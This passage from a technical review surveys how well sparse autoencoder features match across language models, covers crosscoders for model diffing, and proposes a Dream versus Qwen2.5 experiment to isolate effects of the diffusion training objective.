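Even two dictionaries for the same model don't match well. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. When each dictionary had 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of them appeared in both. Top-K autoencoders, the type used in DLM-Scope, were less consistent than those with the older penalty on feature strength. Dream's and Qwen2.5's dictionaries would therefore probably match poorly whatever effect the training objective had.

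In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) measured this baseline while comparing architectures. They used a Transformer, Pythia-160M, and a recurrent model, Mamba-130M, both trained on next-token prediction with the same text collection and tokenizer. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the feature in the other dictionaries whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens.

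| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| a second set of dictionaries for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and so offers twice as many candidates for the best match. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba above 0.95. When Wang, Ge and colleagues compared individual neurons instead, they found almost no agreement.

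The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Any model that receives commas as input can have a feature for them, so a masked and a next-token model that matched only on such features might share little beyond their input.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features across models by correlation, then tested whether the paired directions are arranged similarly in each model. Between middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, a version of CCA that first discards minor directions gave a similarity score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. Correlating the distances between features gave only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs.

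These scores describe only the best-matching features. Lan and colleagues dropped features for punctuation and spaces, and pairs whose five most activating tokens shared no keyword. They also dropped features that several others had matched. Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained. Between Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, only 7% remained and the score was 0.3, even though both are next-token models of the same size and family.

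### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching by training one dictionary on both models at once. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the two models' vectors for the same token. Leaving out constant terms, the version described by Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, computes a single list of feature strengths and uses it to rebuild both vectors:

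$$h = \text{TopK}\big(\tfrac12(E_A x_A + E_B x_B)\big), \qquad \hat{x}_A = D_A h, \qquad \hat{x}_B = D_B h.$$

Each feature has one direction in $D_A$ and another in $D_B$. If these have lengths $a$ and $b$, the ratio $a/(a+b)$ is about 0.5 for a feature that contributes equally to both models and close to 1 for a feature that contributes only to model A.

The ratio can be wrong in both directions. A feature that helps rebuild both vectors reduces the loss more than a feature that helps rebuild only one, so a crosscoder tends to learn shared features first. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average ratio of 0.89, so they still helped rebuild Qwen's vectors. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes the opposite error, in which crosscoders with the older penalty on feature strength can make shared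 features look specific to one model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken address this by reserving some features for each model. In tests on artificial data, this found more of the features that were specific to one model but also produced more false positives. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses a different variant that explicitly designates a group of features as shared.

A shared dictionary can also create agreement between models, because both models' vectors help choose the active features in a crosscoder, making those features active for both by construction. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a shared dictionary on four next-token models and tested what happened when each model chose its features alone. An earlier method, SPARC, had the highest correlations between models when they chose features jointly, but not when they chose separately.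 Their own method did better, with an explained variance of 0.803 for single models, compared with 0.831 for separate dictionaries. An ordinary crosscoder averaged 0.574, largely because it reconstructed Gemma-3 very poorly (0.233). A comparison of training objectives would need to check for such poor reconstruction before concluding that a model lacks certain features.

Several non-exhaustive searches of preprints found no crosscoder trained on models with different objectives. Existing crosscoders compare a model with its fine-tuned version, models with different architectures, or checkpoints from a single training run, as in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025).

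Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama and Qwen and found, among other differences, a feature for Chinese government narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Both models learned by next-token prediction, so these features presumably come from their training data. A crosscoder trained on LLaDA and LLaMA-3 would probably find many such differences, and it would be hard to tell which, if any, came from diffusion training.

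Qwen2.5 and Dream would be a better pair. A researcher could give both models only the beginning of a text and pair the vectors that they use to predict the next word. Showing later words to Dream alone would reveal which features depend on them. As a control, the researcher could train a second crosscoder on Qwen2.5 and a copy of it that had continued next-token training on Dream's data. If that pair had as many model-specific features as Qwen2.5 and Dream, the extra training would be enough to explain them.
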